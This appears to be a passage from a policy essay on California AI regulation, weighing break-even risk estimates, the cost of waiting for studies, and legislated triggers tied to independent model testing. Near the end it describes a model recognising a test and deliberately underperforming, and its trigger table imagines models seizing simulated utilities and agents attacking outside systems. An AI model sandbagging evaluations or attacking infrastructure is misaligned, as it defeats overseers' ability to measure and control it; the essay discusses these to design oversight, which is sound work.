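If the only possible probabilities were 0.1% and 10%, the rule would be worth adopting for anyone who gave the higher one more than a 9% chance of being right, because the average probability would then be above 1%. Someone who thinks 10% is absurd and that the true figure is either 0.1% or 2% would need to be about 47% sure of the higher number. The decision therefore depends mostly on the high estimate, and further study of whether the low estimate should be 0.1% or 0.01% would hardly affect it.

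The claim that the rule halves the risk deserves as much scrutiny as the probability of disaster. If the rule removed only 5% of the risk, the break-even point would rise to 10% a year, and the rule would fall short of breaking even across almost the whole range. In his September 2026 order, Newsom asked about feasibility and effectiveness, which are easier to assess than the probability of disaster because engineers can, for example, test whether a kill switch works.

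Paying extra to avoid a disaster that kills thousands would lower the break-even point. But California's companies and their customers would pay for a benefit shared by the whole world.

### What waiting costs

The cost of waiting for better evidence can be calculated under the same assumptions, though officials often treat waiting as free. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the yearly risk is 10% and an 80% chance that it is 0.1%. The average risk is 2.08%, so adopting the rule now has an expected net benefit of $5.4 billion a year.

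Suppose a one-year study would reveal which figure is right. The state would then keep the rule only if the risk was high, for an average benefit of 0.2 × $45 billion = $9 billion a year. That is $3.6 billion a year more than the $5.4 billion it would expect from keeping the rule without the study. But a state that postpones the rule until the study is finished gives up $5.4 billion in the first year, and the study's added benefit would take another year and a half to make up that loss.

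The state would do better to adopt the rule while running the study, then repeal the rule if the risk proves low. That yields $5.4 billion in the first year and $9 billion a year afterwards. Waiting makes sense if the rule would be hard to repeal, would cost a lot to set up or would prevent the study. It also makes sense if the danger initially seems less likely. If there were only a 5% chance that the risk is 10%, adopting the rule at once would lose about $2 billion a year on average, so the state should study first.

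A real study would reveal much less than this imaginary one. Another year without a catastrophe would barely help distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 10% risk. Better tests would help more, but companies would already be replacing the tested models, so the longer a review took, the more of its findings would be out of date when it was finished.

This argument depends heavily on the possibility of repeal, but legislatures rarely repeal rules just because a study suggests it. Companies that have paid to comply may even want the rule kept, because it makes it harder for new companies to compete. A legislature could deal with this by writing an expiry date into the law, so that supporters have to argue for it again with newer evidence.

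### Triggers agreed in advance

A government can also decide what it will do before it has the evidence. Legislators can write a trigger into law that specifies a finding, who has to make it and the action that follows. AI companies already do something similar. Bommasani and colleagues note that many have published safety frameworks with thresholds that are supposed to trigger specific measures. Anthropic applied its framework in May 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But a company can rewrite its own thresholds, and a state law would be harder to change under commercial pressure.

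A legislature might agree on triggers like these:

| Finding by independent testers | Action that follows |
|---|---|
| A model takes control of a well-defended simulated utility in more than half of its runs | Utilities must isolate their control systems within 90 days |
| A trial shows that AI at least doubles novices' success in key laboratory work | Developers must restrict that kind of help to approved users |
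| A company's agents attack outside systems twice in a year | Inspectors work inside the company until it passes a review |
| Repeated tests find none of these for two years | Some of the reporting duties expire |

People can accept these triggers without agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe, but they have to say in advance what would change their minds, which Newsom did not do in 2024. A sceptic who expects models to fail the utility test loses little by accepting the first trigger. A rule is also easier to agree on before anyone knows which company it will affect.

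The main practical advantage is speed. About 15 months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 13-fold in that time. With a trigger that takes effect in three months, it grows only about 1.7-fold before the safeguard is in place. Legislators can allow for the remaining delay by setting the trigger below the dangerous level:

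trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(m/T)

Here m is the number of months the safeguard takes to put in place and T is the doubling time. If models became dangerous when they could complete 80-hour tasks and the safeguard took a year, the trigger should be set at 10-hour tasks if the doubling time is four months, or at about 24-hour tasks if it is seven months.

Test results are noisy, so the agreement has to specify the number of runs. If a trigger requires success in at least seven of 12 runs, a model with a true success rate of 60% will stay below it about a third of the time, and a model with a true rate of 40% will set it off about 16% of the time. More runs would reduce both errors, and at a few hundred dollars a run, the added expense is very small compared with the consequences of either error.

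Developers could also train a model to do badly on the chosen test, or the model could recognise the test and deliberately underperform. The law could therefore let testers change the tasks without notice. It could also treat a refusal to give testers access as if the model had reached the threshold, since a company could otherwise avoid every trigger by withholding evidence. Anthropic followed a similar principle with Claude Opus 4, when it acted because it could not rule out a danger.

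California does not yet have the independent testing organisations it would need, and officials have until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for them. If legislators pass a law soon after January, its triggers will have to take effect later or rely on existing groups such as AISI and METR.

The state's announcement of the November proposals does not define the hardest triggers, namely what emergency would justify a shutdown and how much self-improvement would be too much. A cap on the speed of AI progress would be almost impossible to enforce at present. METR's estimate for Anthropic was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so a company accused of exceeding a limit of two times could plausibly deny it. The state could more easily check whether a named person had approved each new training run and had the power to stop it.
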